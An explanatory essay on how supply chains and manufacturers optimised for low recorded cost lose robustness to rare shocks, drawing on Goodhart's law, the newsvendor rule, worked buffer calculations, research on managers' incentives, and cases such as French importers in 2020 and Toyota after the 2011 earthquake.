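# Optimising one measure at the cost of robustness: supply chains, food systems and Goodhart's law

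## Efficiency measures, rare shocks and Goodhart's law

Factories, farms and supply networks that run at the lowest possible cost often have little in reserve when something goes badly wrong. Suppose a factory keeps two days' stock of a part from a single supplier. Deliveries arrive on time for years, and the small stock saves the firm money each year. Then a fire closes the supplier for six weeks. The factory uses up its stock in two days and, unless it can find the part elsewhere, stands idle for the remaining 28 working days, even though it has every other part it needs.

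A supply chain is the sequence of firms and transport links that turns raw materials into parts and parts into products, then delivers the products to buyers. These chains have grown longer. The journalist Peter Goodman, interviewed by Parramore in *Why Global Supply Chains Remain Vulnerable*, said that American manufacturers in the 1950s relied mostly on domestic parts and materials, and that imports were generally finished goods. The shipping container and later trade agreements changed that. A single car part may now cross borders dozens of times before final assembly, and its delivery can fail at each crossing.

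Firms hold stock because supply and demand never match exactly. A truck comes late, a machine breaks, customers order more than usual, or the firm orders a full load because it costs less per item than a box a day. But stock ties up money, takes up space, and sometimes spoils or goes out of date. A reserve against disruption is called a buffer, and every buffer costs money even in ordinary times. Stock is one kind, and others include a spare hour in the schedule, a machine that normally stands idle, and a second supplier who could take over the order.

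### Just-in-time and the measures of a lean firm

In just-in-time production, materials arrive only as they are needed, so a plant holds little stock. Kiichiro Toyoda, the founder of Toyota Motor Corporation, proposed it when the company's Koromo plant began operations in 1938. Toyota's *The Origins of Just-in-Time* quotes his aim as "neither shortage nor excess". He worried at least as much about shortage as about excess, though people who cite just-in-time as a reason to cut stock tend to remember only the excess. By Toyota's account, he argued that without tight coordination, a carmaker could have a huge stock of parts and still be unable to build a car because one part was missing.

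A car has more than 30,000 parts, and a customer would wait many months if Toyota began making them only after the order came in. So each stage of production keeps a small store of finished parts. The next stage takes what it needs, and the earlier stage then makes replacements at the pace cars are selling. By Toyota's description, each stage keeps the minimum it needs to restock before the next pick-up. That amount is sensible as long as replenishment continues, but it doesn't allow for a six-week closure.

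The Lean Enterprise Institute's *Toyota Production System* credits the method's development to Taiichi Ohno, Toyota's head of production after the Second World War, who built it up inside the company through the 1950s and 1960s and extended it to suppliers in the 1960s and 1970s. It began to spread in earnest outside Japan in 1984, when Toyota and General Motors set up a joint venture in California. Goodman traces its appeal to post-war Japan's shortage of capital and land, which left firms unable to afford warehouses full of parts. Western managers came to call the approach lean manufacturing. Toyota's own system has a second pillar besides just-in-time, stopping the line as soon as a fault appears, but in discussions of supply risk "lean" usually means only running with small buffers to save cost.

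A few standard measures indicate how lean a firm is. Unit cost is the total cost of production divided by the number of units. Inventory turnover is the cost of the goods a firm sells in a year divided by the average value of its stock. The inventory-to-sales ratio is the value of its stock divided by a month's sales. A firm with $10 million of stock that sells $12.5 million of goods a month, and whose goods sold cost it $120 million a year, has a turnover of 12 and an inventory-to-sales ratio of 0.8. If it halves its stock and sells as much as before, turnover doubles to 24 and the ratio falls to 0.4. Unit cost also falls a little, because the firm spends less on storage and borrowing.

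Investors also watch return on assets, which is profit divided by the value of everything the firm owns. Stock is an asset, so cutting it reduces the divisor and raises the return, an effect Goodman calls "a magic metric for Wall Street". If the same firm makes $10 million on assets of $100 million, its return is 10%. If it then runs down $5 million of stock and pays the cash out to shareholders, its return rises to 10.5% with no change in profit.

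None of these figures measures how a supplier's closure would affect output. Firms also track late deliveries and missed orders, which increase when stock is too low to cover ordinary variation, but they can't use these measures to foresee a closure that happens once in twenty years.

### Robustness and resilience

Robustness is the ability to keep working through a shock, while resilience is the ability to recover after a shock has stopped or reduced operation. Writers on supply chains often treat the two as the same. Chatham House, the London policy institute, notes that resilience has no agreed definition in this field and that only some authors distinguish it from robustness. The distinction is useful because the two qualities need different measures. The University of Auckland's *Resilience and robustness in the supply chain* measures robustness by the service level during the disruption,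 roughly the share of demand that a firm still meets, and resilience by the time the firm takes to recover.

A factory with thirty days of stock is robust to the six-week closure, while one with two days of stock that can qualify a new supplier within a week is resilient but not robust. The second factory's owners may have chosen this deliberately. Miroudot (2020), an economist at the OECD, observes that some firms accept the risk of a stoppage and plan for the time to recover instead of paying for robustness. Miroudot also notes that complex chains with production in several countries tend to be less robust but recover more quickly, and that buying from a single supplier can be a strategy for resilience, while keeping several is a strategy for robustness. To judge whether a stoppage was the result of a mistake, one therefore has to know what protection would have cost and what the firm thought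 it was choosing.

### Goodhart's law and overfitting

A firm's owners want a low unit cost, but they also want the firm to keep making and selling things in good years and bad. Customers and the public may want that even more than the owners do. The true goal is what all these people want, including how the system performs under rare shocks. A proxy is the quantity that managers measure and optimise in its place.

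Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) formalise the relation in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Each possible state *s* of a system has a value *G(s)* to the person in charge, who doesn't know enough to act on *G* directly and so acts on a measure *M(s)*, for instance by allowing only states in which *M(s)* is at least some threshold *c*. Raising *c* may well raise *G* at first, but the selection itself can break the statistical link between *M* and *G*, through causes ranging from noise in the measure to deliberate gaming. Over-optimisation means pushing *M* past the point where *G* begins to fall. For the factory, *M* could be low unit cost over the past few years, while *G* also depends on what would happen in a closure, which those years did not include.

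Goodhart's law, the best-known name for this kind of failure, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the growth of the money supply to control inflation. There are several ways to measure the money supply, and each country chose the measure, or aggregate, that had so far tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 could explain some of this, but the British economist Charles Goodhart was struck that the breakdown seemed worst in the aggregates that governments had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in July 1975 he proposed a law that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the conference papers, identifies *Problems of Monetary Management* as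 the paper that first referred to the law.

Goodhart did not mean his law as a theory. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. Later evidence gave it some support. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* cites a 1985 study by Andersen of several developed economies, in which each country's targeted monetary aggregate behaved differently from the untargeted ones. This is weaker than the collapse the law predicts, but it points to the targeting itself as a cause. Goodhart's explanation is that people change their behaviour once a target affects them, and that the authorities also have reason to adjust their own conduct, or to overlook manipulation, so that they can report success.

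The version most people now quote is broader. *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's paper on the audit of British universities, states it as follows: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Goodhart's sentence is about an observed regularity that is then used for control, while Strathern's covers any measure that becomes a target, whether or not anyone checked how well it tracked the goal. The difference matters for supply chains because probably few firms ever established a statistical relationship between low stock and long-run survival that could then collapse.

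Overfitting is a related idea from statistics and machine learning. A model overfits when it matches its training data, the examples it learns from, so closely that it does worse on new data. For instance, a curve that bends to pass exactly through ten scattered points may predict an eleventh very badly.

Overfitting and Goodhart's law overlap but are not the same. Hennessy and Goodhart (2023), in *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning*, describe an overfitted model as one with low bias but high variance, meaning that its estimates depend too much on the particular sample behind them. They set out to solve a different problem, in which the training data are clean but the predictions go wrong because people later alter the inputs, at some cost to themselves, to get a better score. A lender's formula could fail in this way without being overfitted.

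### The claim about rare shocks

Together, these ideas suggest that systems become fragile when firms judge managers by measures that leave out rare shocks, because the managers then gain by removing protection against them. A buffer costs money every year but helps only when a shock comes, so a record without a shock shows the cost and none of the benefit. Such records are common. If a closure has a 5% chance of happening in any year, independently of other years, the chance that a ten-year record contains none is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. For a manager who stays four years, it is about 81%. Goodman similarly argues that a chief executive who pays for spare parts lowers current earnings, while one who does without them can hope that the shock will come under a successor.

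Goodman's examples fit the claim imperfectly, because the losses did not depend on a rare shock. A Minnesota maker of backup generators for hospitals cut its stock on the advice of the consultancy McKinsey, over the objections of an employee who had worked there for twenty years. It then ran short of sheet-metal brackets that cost $5 each and paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for expedited deliveries. On American railways, managers watched "dwell time", the time a rail car spends standing still. Under pressure to reduce it, staff at a Nebraska yard attached cars to whichever train was leaving next, and cargo for California went to Oregon. In both cases people improved a number and made the business worse, as Strathern's sentence would lead one to expect. But these losses came from routine operations, where managers could in principle have seen them and changed course. A harder case is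 a firm whose lean operation saves money every year until a fire destroys its supplier. Goodman calls just-in-time itself "a wonderful idea" that worked very well for Toyota, and blames the executives and consultants who turned it into a crude order to slash stock.

Computer scientists have described this loss of robustness as overfitting. They argue that an efficient firm lacks the idle workers and spare capacity that would have absorbed an unexpected shock, just as an efficient structure lacks the surplus material that would have borne an unexpected load. On this view, an efficient system is brittle by definition, and the shortages that followed the pandemic are what one would expect of an economy fitted too closely to decades of calm. A stronger claim from machine learning is that optimising almost any proxy hard enough will eventually worsen results on the true goal, not just stop improving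 them.

The argument from definition works only if efficiency means using the fewest resources in the conditions the firm expects. If bad years count too, a buffer that pays for itself over two decades is not waste, and a firm that scraps it becomes less efficient, whatever its accounts show for this quarter. Some savings don't reduce robustness, because the thing removed protected nobody. Other buffers cost more than the losses they would prevent, so a firm is right to go without them even though that leaves it fragile.

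Assessing this claim requires answering three separate questions. When does efficiency reduce robustness? When it does, is the cause Goodhart's law or something more ordinary, such as a reasonable risk that turned out badly or harm that falls on someone else? What can firms and governments do about it, and what would they have to give up?

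## How minimising recorded cost removes safety stock

Inside a single firm, the trade-off between efficiency and robustness often comes down to how much stock to hold. The textbook answer is the newsvendor rule, which takes its name from a street seller who must decide each morning how many papers to buy. Suppose a paper costs the seller $1, sells for $4 and is worthless by evening. Each customer who finds the stand empty costs the seller $3 in lost profit, and each unsold copy costs $1. One more copy is worth buying as long as the chance of selling it, times $3, exceeds the chance that it stays unsold, times $1. The two sides balance when the seller has a 75% chance of meeting the whole day's demand. In general, the seller should stock up to the point where

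chance of meeting demand = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + excess cost)

To use the rule, the seller has to know how likely each level of demand is. Kumar and Mouchtaki (2026), in *What is the Value of Censored Data?*, point out that few real sellers do. Most work from past sales, and sales can't exceed stock. A seller who always buys 50 papers and always sells out can't tell whether 51 people wanted one or 200. The seller can't find out from more records of the same kind, but a few deliberately large orders help a great deal. In one calculation with 50 past observations, having enough stock to meet all demand in five of them cut the worst-case loss of a standard method by about 61%.

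A factory with an unreliable supplier faces a similar problem. Its managers don't know how many weeks of stock they will have to draw on. In most years they will need none, but if the supplier closes for six weeks, they will need six weeks' worth.

### A six-week stoppage

Suppose that holding enough parts for one week of production, or one week of cover, costs the factory 1 a year, where the unit might be $10,000. In any year there is a 4% chance that the supplier stops for six weeks. Each week in which the factory has no parts costs it 40. With *b* weeks of cover, the factory runs out for 6 − *b* weeks of a stoppage, or not at all if *b* is six or more. Its expected annual cost is therefore

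*b* + 0.04 × 40 × max(6 − *b*, 0) = *b* + 1.6 × max(6 − *b*, 0)

In a year without a stoppage, the cost in the accounts is simply *b*.

| Weeks of cover | Cost in a year without a stoppage | Cost in a year with a stoppage | Expected annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 3 | 123 | 7.8 |
| 0 | 0 | 240 | 9.6 |

A manager who cuts cover from twelve weeks to six saves 6 a year without adding to the expected loss from stoppages, because no stoppage in this example lasts longer than six weeks. The cut improves both the recorded cost and the true goal. Below six weeks, each further week removed still saves 1 in an ordinary year, but it adds 1.6 to the expected loss from stoppages, so the factory is worse off by 0.6. Over-optimisation starts here, but the accounts do not show it, because in quiet years the recorded cost falls by the same amount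 for every week removed.

The newsvendor rule gives the same answer. A week of cover that the factory doesn't need wastes 1. A week that it needs but doesn't have costs a net 39, which is the loss of 40 less the 1 saved by not holding the stock. The factory should therefore hold enough stock to have at least a 39/40, or 97.5%, chance of getting through a year without running out. With no buffer the chance is only 96%, so it needs the full six weeks.

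Adding a second measure, such as the service level, might not expose the problem. With no buffer, this factory can expect to have parts in about 99.5% of weeks, which would satisfy most targets. Joannes Vermorel, the founder of the supply-chain software company Lokad, makes the related complaint that a service level is the same whether the shortage is one unit or a million.

### Choosing a buffer from a short record

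Suppose the manager doesn't know about the 4% and looks back over ten years for the level of cover that would have cost least. The probability that those years contain no stoppage is 0.96¹⁰, or about 66%. If they contain none, the cost of each option on that record is *b*, and even a careful and honest manager would conclude that the cheapest choice is zero cover.

If the decade contains a stoppage, the same method leads to six weeks of cover. The method costs the factory about 8.4 a year on average across both cases, 40% more than a manager who knew the odds would pay.

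Besbes and Mouchtaki (2021), in *How Big Should Your Data Really Be?*, proved that this method does worst in the newsvendor problem when demand has only two possible values, which forces a choice between extremes, much like the one here between zero and six weeks. For a firm whose costs call for meeting demand 90% of the time, using the method with 20 observations costs at most 26.8% more than the best choice, and with 100 observations at most 8.1% more. They find this encouraging because tens of observations are enough for decent decisions. A newspaper seller collects 100 observations in a little over three months, but a factory waiting to see whether its supplier closes gets only one a year.

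Besbes and Mouchtaki also found that more data can make the method perform worse, and the factory's numbers show how. A single stoppage with no buffer costs 240. Spread over 39 years, that is 6.2 a year, slightly more than the 6 that a six-week buffer costs, so the method picks the buffer. Spread over 41 years, it is 5.9 a year, so the method picks no buffer. The chance that the manager ends up without a buffer therefore rises from about 20% with 39 years of records to 51% with 41.

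Even for a manager who tries to estimate the probability of a stoppage, ten years without one are weak evidence that the supplier is safe enough to do without a buffer. If a stoppage costs 40 and the buffer costs 1 a year, the buffer is worth holding when the annual chance of a stoppage is above 2.5%. The chance of ten years without a stoppage is 78% if the annual risk is 2.5%, and still 66% if it is 4%.

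The firm could also find out how often comparable suppliers have closed, which is probably the best remedy for a short record. But Snyder and Shen warn in *Managing Disruptions to Supply Chains* that the probability and length of a disruption can be very hard to estimate in practice. In *Uncertainty of Supply Chains*, Kancs (2024) models decision-makers who know too little about certain shocks, including the COVID-19 pandemic, to confidently assign them a probability.

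Underestimating the chance of a disruption also tends to cost more than overestimating it. *Facility Location Decisions with Random Disruptions and Imperfect Estimation* reports this result from a simplified model of where to put facilities and which to protect. The same is true of the factory. A manager who believes a stoppage is impossible holds no safety stock, which costs the firm an extra 3.6 a year. A manager who believes the chance is 10% holds six weeks of stock, the same as one who knows the true chance, so the mistake costs nothing.

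Managers who rely on memory instead of calculation probably do no better. According to *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk*, people who learn about risks from experience tend to act as if rare events mattered less than they do. The effect is strongest in people with little experience, because a small sample seldom contains the rare event, but it can persist in very experienced people if they rely on the last few cases. *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice* describes the same tendency in laboratory choices where the rare event has less than a 20% chance, and notes that researchers have generally studied rare events and extreme ones separately. A six-week stoppage is both rare and extreme, so the size of the effect here is uncertain.

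### When holding no buffer is right

If an uncovered week costs 20 instead of 40, the expected annual cost is 4.8 with no cover and 6 with six weeks of cover, so the lean factory is right to hold no buffer. The factory can expect about one stoppage every 25 years, and a six-week buffer costs 150 over that time. Without the buffer, the stoppage costs 240 if each week costs 40, and 120 if each week costs 20. The break-even point is a loss of 25 a week.

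Operations researchers treat going without protection against supply disruptions as a legitimate strategy. *On the Value of Mitigation and Contingency Strategies* (Tomlin, 2006) models a firm that can buy from a cheap, unreliable supplier or a more expensive, reliable one. According to Snyder and Shen's summary of the result, the best choice among holding stock, using two suppliers and accepting the risk depends on how long and how frequent the disruptions are.

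Suppose one manager holds no safety stock after calculating that an uncovered week costs 20, and another holds none only because ten years have passed without a disruption. Their accounts are identical until the supplier closes. Even then, a loss of 120 in one year doesn't show that the first manager was wrong.

Two assumptions may make holding no buffer look better than it is. The first is that average cost is the right measure, which suits a firm that can absorb a loss of 120. A firm that would go bankrupt might sensibly pay an extra 1.2 a year to avoid that loss, and could plan around conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst few per cent of cases. The second is that only the factory's own losses of 20 a week count. If its customers lose another 20 a week, a buffer would lower the combined cost to the factory and its customers, even though it would raise the factory's own.

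Outside a simple example, a firm can also usually choose how much cover to hold. If stoppages vary in length, the first few weeks of cover help most, because both short and long stoppages draw on them. Snyder and Shen simulated a supply chain and found that spending 2% more than the cost of the design that would be cheapest without disruptions reduced the number of stockouts by 21%. A firm that has cut stock to minimise recorded cost may therefore be able to regain a good deal of protection for little money.

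### Managers' incentives to cut stock

So far the manager has wanted what the firm wants and has erred only for lack of information. But many managers would gain from cutting stock even if they knew about the 4% yearly chance of a stoppage. For example, a manager might stay four years and earn a bonus in each year that recorded cost is below 3. This manager never gets the bonus with six weeks of cover, but gets it in 96% of years with none. Without cover, the manager also has an 85% chance of leaving before any stoppage happens, and the firm bears the stoppage cost of 240.

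A yearly cycle may make people plan less far ahead even when their pay gives them no reason to. Becker-Peth, Hoberg and Protopappa-Sieke (2019), in *Multiperiod Inventory Management with Budget Cycles*, had 112 students in Cologne order stock over 16 rounds, with unsold units carrying over to the next round, and paid them on the total cash they made. Some students saw the rounds as a single series and others saw them grouped into "years", which should have made no difference. Students whose years had two rounds aimed for an average of 60.4 units in the first and 53.4 in the second, while those without years showed no such pattern. The researchers estimate that the students with years gave cash from later years only about two thirds of its proper weight. The experiment involved ordinary swings in demand, with no rare shock, so it doesn't show how much protection against such a shock people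 would give up.

Becker-Peth and colleagues also calculated the best stock target for a manager whose responsibility really ends, through job rotation or a fixed-term contract. In their set-up, the target falls from about 71 units to 50 in the last round, because leftover stock is worth nothing to a manager who won't be there to sell it.

Company accounts contain a similar dip. *The inverse hockey stick effect* (Hoberg, Badorf and Lapp, 2017) found that manufacturers reduce stock in the last quarter of the financial year and build it up again in the next. Across 4,877 companies listed in the United States, the average cut was between 3.3% and 8.6%, depending on the industry, and 17.5% among companies chasing cash-flow targets (Kühne Logistics University, *Inventory at The Fiscal Year-End*, 2017). The cut also appeared in firms whose financial year doesn't end in December, so Christmas and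 other seasonal effects can't explain it. Hoberg says that some firms refuse deliveries just before the year ends and then make up the lost output with overtime, so that managers can meet their stock targets and collect a full bonus.

These cuts are strong evidence that managers adjust stock to make the accounts look better, but weaker evidence that this leaves factories short of safety stock. Most of the stock comes back within months, and a factory that cut six weeks of stock by 6% would still have more than five and a half weeks left.

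Most large companies set their executives' annual bonuses by formula. *2025 Top 250 Annual Incentive Plan Report* (Suh, Womark and Gibbons, 2025) found bonus plans with preset measures and weights at 93% of the 250 largest companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Few plans seem to target inventory directly. Of the 48 companies in *Trends in Executive Compensation* (Compensation Advisory Partners, 2025), only 4% used working capital, which is roughly inventory plus what customers owe, minus what the firm owes its suppliers. But 60% used cash flow, which improves immediately when a firm stops buying parts. A more direct example is the 2025 bonus plan of Cornerstone Building Brands (2025), a maker of building products, which lists working capital as a percentage of sales among its measures.

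Some firms tie executive pay to measures closely related to return on assets, which rises when a firm sells off stock. Industrial manufacturers often use return on invested capital, according to WTW's *Where capital is king* (2025). Other firms use residual income, which is profit minus a charge for the capital the business ties up. *Adopting residual income-based compensation plans* (Wallace, 1997) compared firms that began paying managers on residual income with firms that kept paying on ordinary earnings. Sonneveld, reviewing the results, reports that managers under the new plans invested less, sold more assets and got more sales from the assets they kept. The effect may not be general, since *How Does Residual Income Affect Investment?* found opposite investment patterns depending on whether managers had previously been paid on earnings or on return on investment.

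It is reasonable to charge managers for holding stock, because stock ties up money. But if the firm does not also charge them for the risk of running out, they may cut stock too far. Managers who paid nothing for stock would have no reason to cut it, and might keep a six-week buffer by accident. Charging only for stock can therefore lead to a worse decision than charging for neither.

Other incentives lead managers to hold too much stock. Under the usual accounting rules, the cost of making a product counts against profit only when the firm sells it. A factory that makes more than it can sell spreads its rent and machinery costs over more units, which lowers the reported cost of each unit sold. A firm can therefore report a low unit cost while holding a large buffer. *The Effects of Stock-Based Incentives on Inventory Management* examined American retailers and manufacturers and found more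 excess inventory where top executives had more pay tied to the share price. The link weakened after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 tightened the rules on financial reporting. Managers have reason to cut stock when holding it worsens the measure they are judged on, such as cash flow or return on assets, or when investors value firms less for holding it. *Inventory and the Stock Market*, by Lai, found strong support for the hypothesis that firms cut stock when the market discounts companies that hold a lot.

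Managers who prevent a stoppage also have little to show for it. The title of Repenning and Sterman (2001), *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, quotes an engineer at a car company. They argue that most organisations reward people who rescue a project at the last minute over people who prevent the crisis, and that the rescuers, once senior, tend to promote others like themselves. One project leader they interviewed attributed their own career to this. The evidence comes from interviews, not promotion records, and mostly concerns skipped maintenance and training, where harm builds up gradually and almost surely. A missing buffer may do no harm for decades, so credit for keeping one is even harder to assign. If the supplier closes, a manager with six weeks of stock has an uneventful year at a cost of 6. A manager with no stock who restarts the plant after four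 weeks by flying in parts has lost the firm at least 160, and may get credit for saving the other 80.

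## What happened to lean manufacturers when supply failed

Whether manufacturers benefit from running lean depends on how much they gain in ordinary years and how much they lose when deliveries stop. Economists have estimated both from company accounts and customs records. They can't randomly assign firms to adopt just-in-time production, so they struggle to separate its effects from those of the good management that often comes with it.

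### Gains in ordinary years and losses in bad ones

In surveys from 2007 and 2015, about 70% of American manufacturers reported using lean methods. For *Spread Too Thin* (2023), Ortiz, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, searched news reports and regulatory filings for phrases such as "just-in-time" and "zero inventory" to find out when individual firms had adopted them. Ortiz could date the switch for about 185 of the roughly 2,500 listed manufacturers in the sample, which covered 1971 to 2019.

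After firms adopted just-in-time, their inventory-to-sales ratio fell by about 13%, their sales rose by 9% and their sales per worker rose by 7.5%, after adjusting for changes in the rest of their sector. Their sales growth was also 17% less volatile than that of other firms in the sector, and their employment growth was 23% less volatile. According to Ortiz, this is because a firm placing small, frequent orders can match its purchases to its production, while a firm that buys in large batches swings between having too much stock and too little.

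Ortiz does not claim that just-in-time caused all of this. More productive firms are more likely to adopt it, and they might have grown anyway. The causal evidence is weaker for volatility, because Ortiz compares adopters with other firms rather than with their own earlier record, and steadier firms may have been more likely to adopt. An average gain also does not mean that every further cut in stock brings the same benefit. Isaksson and Seifert (2014), in *Inventory Leanness and the Financial Performance of the Firm*, studied 4,324 American manufacturers and found that the relationship between leanness and financial performance was not linear.

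The losses appear when supply tightens. One sign of tight supply is a growing national backlog of orders that manufacturers have accepted but not yet shipped, as happened after COVID-19 began. Ortiz found that when the backlog rises by 1% relative to new orders, sales fall by about 0.16% at firms that don't use just-in-time and by a further 0.05% to 0.08% at firms that do.

Ortiz also matched firms to their suppliers, and the suppliers to records of severe weather. When bad weather struck around a supplier's headquarters, sales fell 8.6% more at its just-in-time customers than at its other customers, and employment fell 6.6% more. These are Ortiz's most direct figures for what a lean firm loses, but they come from only 172 firms, and the employment result is statistically weak. A broader comparison of 349 firms, which did not compare customers of the same supplier with each other, found extra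 falls of 2.5% and 1.4%, small enough to be due to chance. However, the measured effect is probably smaller than the real one, because a supplier's factories may be far from its headquarters.

Taken at face value, an adopter gains 9% every year and loses about as much, 8.6%, in a year of bad weather, so such weather would have to come roughly every year to cancel the gain. But these figures measure sales rather than profits, and a storm near a supplier's head office disrupts supply less than a six-week closure.

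### A model of a lean economy

Ortiz built a model to estimate what a large shock does when many firms are lean. In the model, firms make goods from materials they hold in stock. Placing an order costs the same whatever its size, but that cost varies over time. A firm with stock can wait until ordering is cheaper, but one that has run out must order or produce nothing. Firms can pay to adopt just-in-time, which lowers their ordering costs, so they place smaller, more frequent orders.

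Ortiz fitted the model separately to data from 1971–1989 and 1990–2019. In normal times, the later, leaner economy has 8.8% higher profits and 7.8% higher output than the earlier one. Households gain much less, equivalent to 0.38% more consumption, partly because the extra orders push up the price of materials.

Ortiz then simulated a sudden rise in the cost of ordering in both economies, large enough to cut output in the leaner one by 2.2%, as much as American GDP fell in 2020. Firms with little stock put off ordering and used fewer materials. At first, output fell about 1.7 percentage points more in the leaner economy than in the other, and the total loss before recovery was more than twice as large. When Ortiz also made the materials costlier to produce, the initial gap narrowed to about 1 point. The model leaves out government support and the pandemic's effects on workers and on demand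 for services, so we can't use it to estimate how much of the 2020 recession was due to lean production.

On Ortiz's numbers, I roughly estimate that lean production leaves the economy better off overall unless shocks on the scale of 2020 come about once a decade or more often. If the extra loss starts at 1.7% of a year's output and halves each year, as the shock does in the model, it adds up to about 3.4%. A gain of 0.38% a year would make up for that in nine years. This treats all lost output as lost consumption, which probably overstates the harm to households.

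The size of the effects is much less certain than their direction. An earlier version of the paper, Ortiz's *Spread Too Thin* (2022), covered about 200 adopters among some 5,000 firms from 1980 to 2018. Its estimates of the changes in stock and sales after adoption, 13% and 9%, were almost the same as the later version's. But adopters' sales growth was only about 7% less volatile than other firms', and bad weather, measured this time at the firm's own headquarters, reduced adopters' sales by only 3% more than other firms'.

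The model's results changed most. In the 2022 version, just-in-time raises the value of firms by 1.3%, and a supply shock makes output fall about 15% further than without just-in-time, for example by 2.3% instead of 2%. One reason the results differ is that the 2022 version compares the actual economy with one that has no just-in-time at all, while the 2023 version compares it with the economy of the 1970s and 1980s, when ordering costs were also different. The 2023 figures may therefore include gains and fragility that came from other changes, such as the shift from rail to trucks. The paper doesn't provide a reliable single estimate of how much lean production worsens a supply shock.

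In both versions, the shock takes firms by surprise. Ortiz explains that the trade-off arises because firms ignore the possibility of a large shock in their own decisions, though the trade-off persists if they partly expect one. The model therefore assumes that firms make much the same mistake as the manager who plans from ten quiet years. It gives an estimate of the losses from this mistake, but no evidence that real managers make it.

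### French importers during China's 2020 lockdown

In late January 2020, China began closing factories to contain COVID-19, a month or two before the pandemic slowed production in the rest of the world. Martin, Lafrogne-Joussier and Mejean (2021), in *Supply shocks in supply chains*, used this interval to study how a sudden loss of inputs affects firms. They used French customs records to identify 33,483 firms that both imported materials or parts and exported goods. They then compared the 14,880 that had bought inputs from China in the previous five months with the 18,603 that had not.

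By April, exports at the firms with Chinese suppliers had fallen 15% relative to the others, and domestic sales had fallen 12%. By June the gap had closed. The final version of *Supply shocks in supply chains* (Lafrogne-Joussier, Martin and Mejean, 2023) puts the average loss over the five months from February at 5% of exports and 5.5% of domestic sales. The true loss was probably larger, since firms that bought nothing from China might still have had suppliers that did. Seasonal swings in trade probably don't explain the drop, because the same comparison for the previous year showed none.

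Among exposed firms, the quarter with the highest share of Chinese inputs lost about as much in exports as the rest. The researchers had expected this because one missing part can hold up the whole product, the same problem that worried Kiichiro Toyoda.

Exports held up better at firms with more stock. Martin and colleagues used 2018 balance sheets to work out how many days of sales each firm's stock would cover, and picked out the top fifth in each industry. Imports fell about as much at these firms as at the others, as expected, since holding stock doesn't restore supply from closed Chinese factories. But their exports showed no statistically significant drop, while exports fell at exposed firms with less stock. The balance sheets don't separate parts from finished goods, and they give the stock on a single day more than a year before the lockdown. When the researchers instead counted any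 firm with more than 45 days of stock as well stocked, the difference was similar but less certain.

The shock was also short. Stock that lasts two months is very useful if deliveries resume after six weeks, but much less useful in a shortage that lasts a year. Martin and colleagues note that after 18 months of the pandemic, stocks in French manufacturing were historically low.

Buying from several countries did not measurably help. Just over 40% of the exposed firms already bought each of their main Chinese inputs from at least one other country, but their exports fell about as much as those of firms that had relied on China alone. The main reason seems to be that many of the firms without a second source found one once the lockdown began, which made them resilient but not robust in Miroudot's terms.

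The existence of alternative suppliers probably still protected most of the exposed firms, whether or not they had used those suppliers before. About 5% of the exposed firms depended on products for which China supplied at least 60% of world exports, and their own exports fell much further than the others'. Among standardised goods, for which one supplier can easily replace another, firms with several sources did seem to do better, but the result was statistically weaker because few firms qualified. The findings might also have been different if the shock had remained in one country for longer, since the pandemic soon reached the alternative suppliers too.

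### Firms with few suppliers hold more stock

French manufacturers with only one source tend to hold more stock than others, which they would not do if managers simply removed every buffer that did nothing for the current year's accounts. *Inventories, Diversification, and Trade Vulnerabilities* (Lafrogne-Joussier, 2025), a study for the national statistics institute INSEE, examined French manufacturers from 2012 to 2023. It measured the materials and parts each firm had left at the end of the year as a share of everything it had available to use that year. Among importers, the smallest tenth by sales had about 25% left, and the largest tenth about 15%. The smallest firms bought each imported product from little more than one country, and the largest from four or five.

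Small firms may find it too expensive to set up a relationship with a second supplier, and hold stock instead. But much of the pattern comes from firm size. After Lafrogne-Joussier controls for a firm's sales, industry and imports, doubling the number of source countries is associated with a stock share only about half a percentage point lower, against an average of 22%. This relationship appears in most of the paper's tests, but its small size makes it modest evidence that firms deliberately hold stock where they lack alternatives.

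Stocks also matter for governments' lists of products whose supply is at risk, which are usually based on how many countries a product comes from. Of 3,175 materials and parts that French manufacturers imported, Lafrogne-Joussier found 174 that came from at most two countries on average and whose world supply was also concentrated, which would make a replacement hard to find. The importing firms held at least a month of stock for 95 of these. Excluding those leaves 79 products at risk, fewer than half of the 174.

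The reduction depends heavily on how much stock counts as enough. With a two-month test, 132 products remain at risk, and with a three-month test, 158 do. The factory facing a six-week closure could pass the one-month test with only five weeks of stock. The stock figures also combine all of a firm's inputs, so a firm with four months of steel and no cobalt would count as well supplied with cobalt. The 79 products make up only 0.2% of the imports by value, but production can stop for lack of a low-value part.

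### Toyota after the 2011 earthquake

On 11 March 2011 a magnitude 9 earthquake and a tsunami struck north-eastern Japan. Toyota's own history, *Establishment of Companywide Countermeasures Headquarters and Emergency Response Measures in Disaster Regions*, describes the damage to its production sites as relatively minor, but the company suspended work at all its plants in Japan from 14 March, at first to make sure that employees and their families were safe. Workers at a plant in Kanegasaki, near the epicentre, finished most of the repairs in less than a week, but it stayed closed for another month, according to WardsAuto.

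The larger problem was parts. More than 300 of Toyota's direct and indirect suppliers reported damage, and four weeks after the earthquake Toyota was still identifying some of the firms that made chemicals and resins for its suppliers' suppliers. One pearl-effect paint pigment came from a single factory in Fukushima, which closed for nearly two months. The worst shortage was of electronics. A plant of the chipmaker Renesas, which had supplied a quarter of the car industry's microprocessors, was effectively out of action for half a year.

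In April, Toyota (2011) expected production to return fully to normal only in November or December, but worldwide output was back at its earlier level in September (Claims Journal, *Toyota's Car Production Back at Pre-Tsunami Levels*, 2011). Toyota had feared losing 2 million vehicles but lost 370,000, 220,000 of them in the first month (Tech Wire Asia, *Japan Automakers are Back, a Year After Disaster*). Its suppliers and customers had helped each other. Nearly 2,000 engineers from other companies went to the Renesas plant to clear debris and reposition machines.

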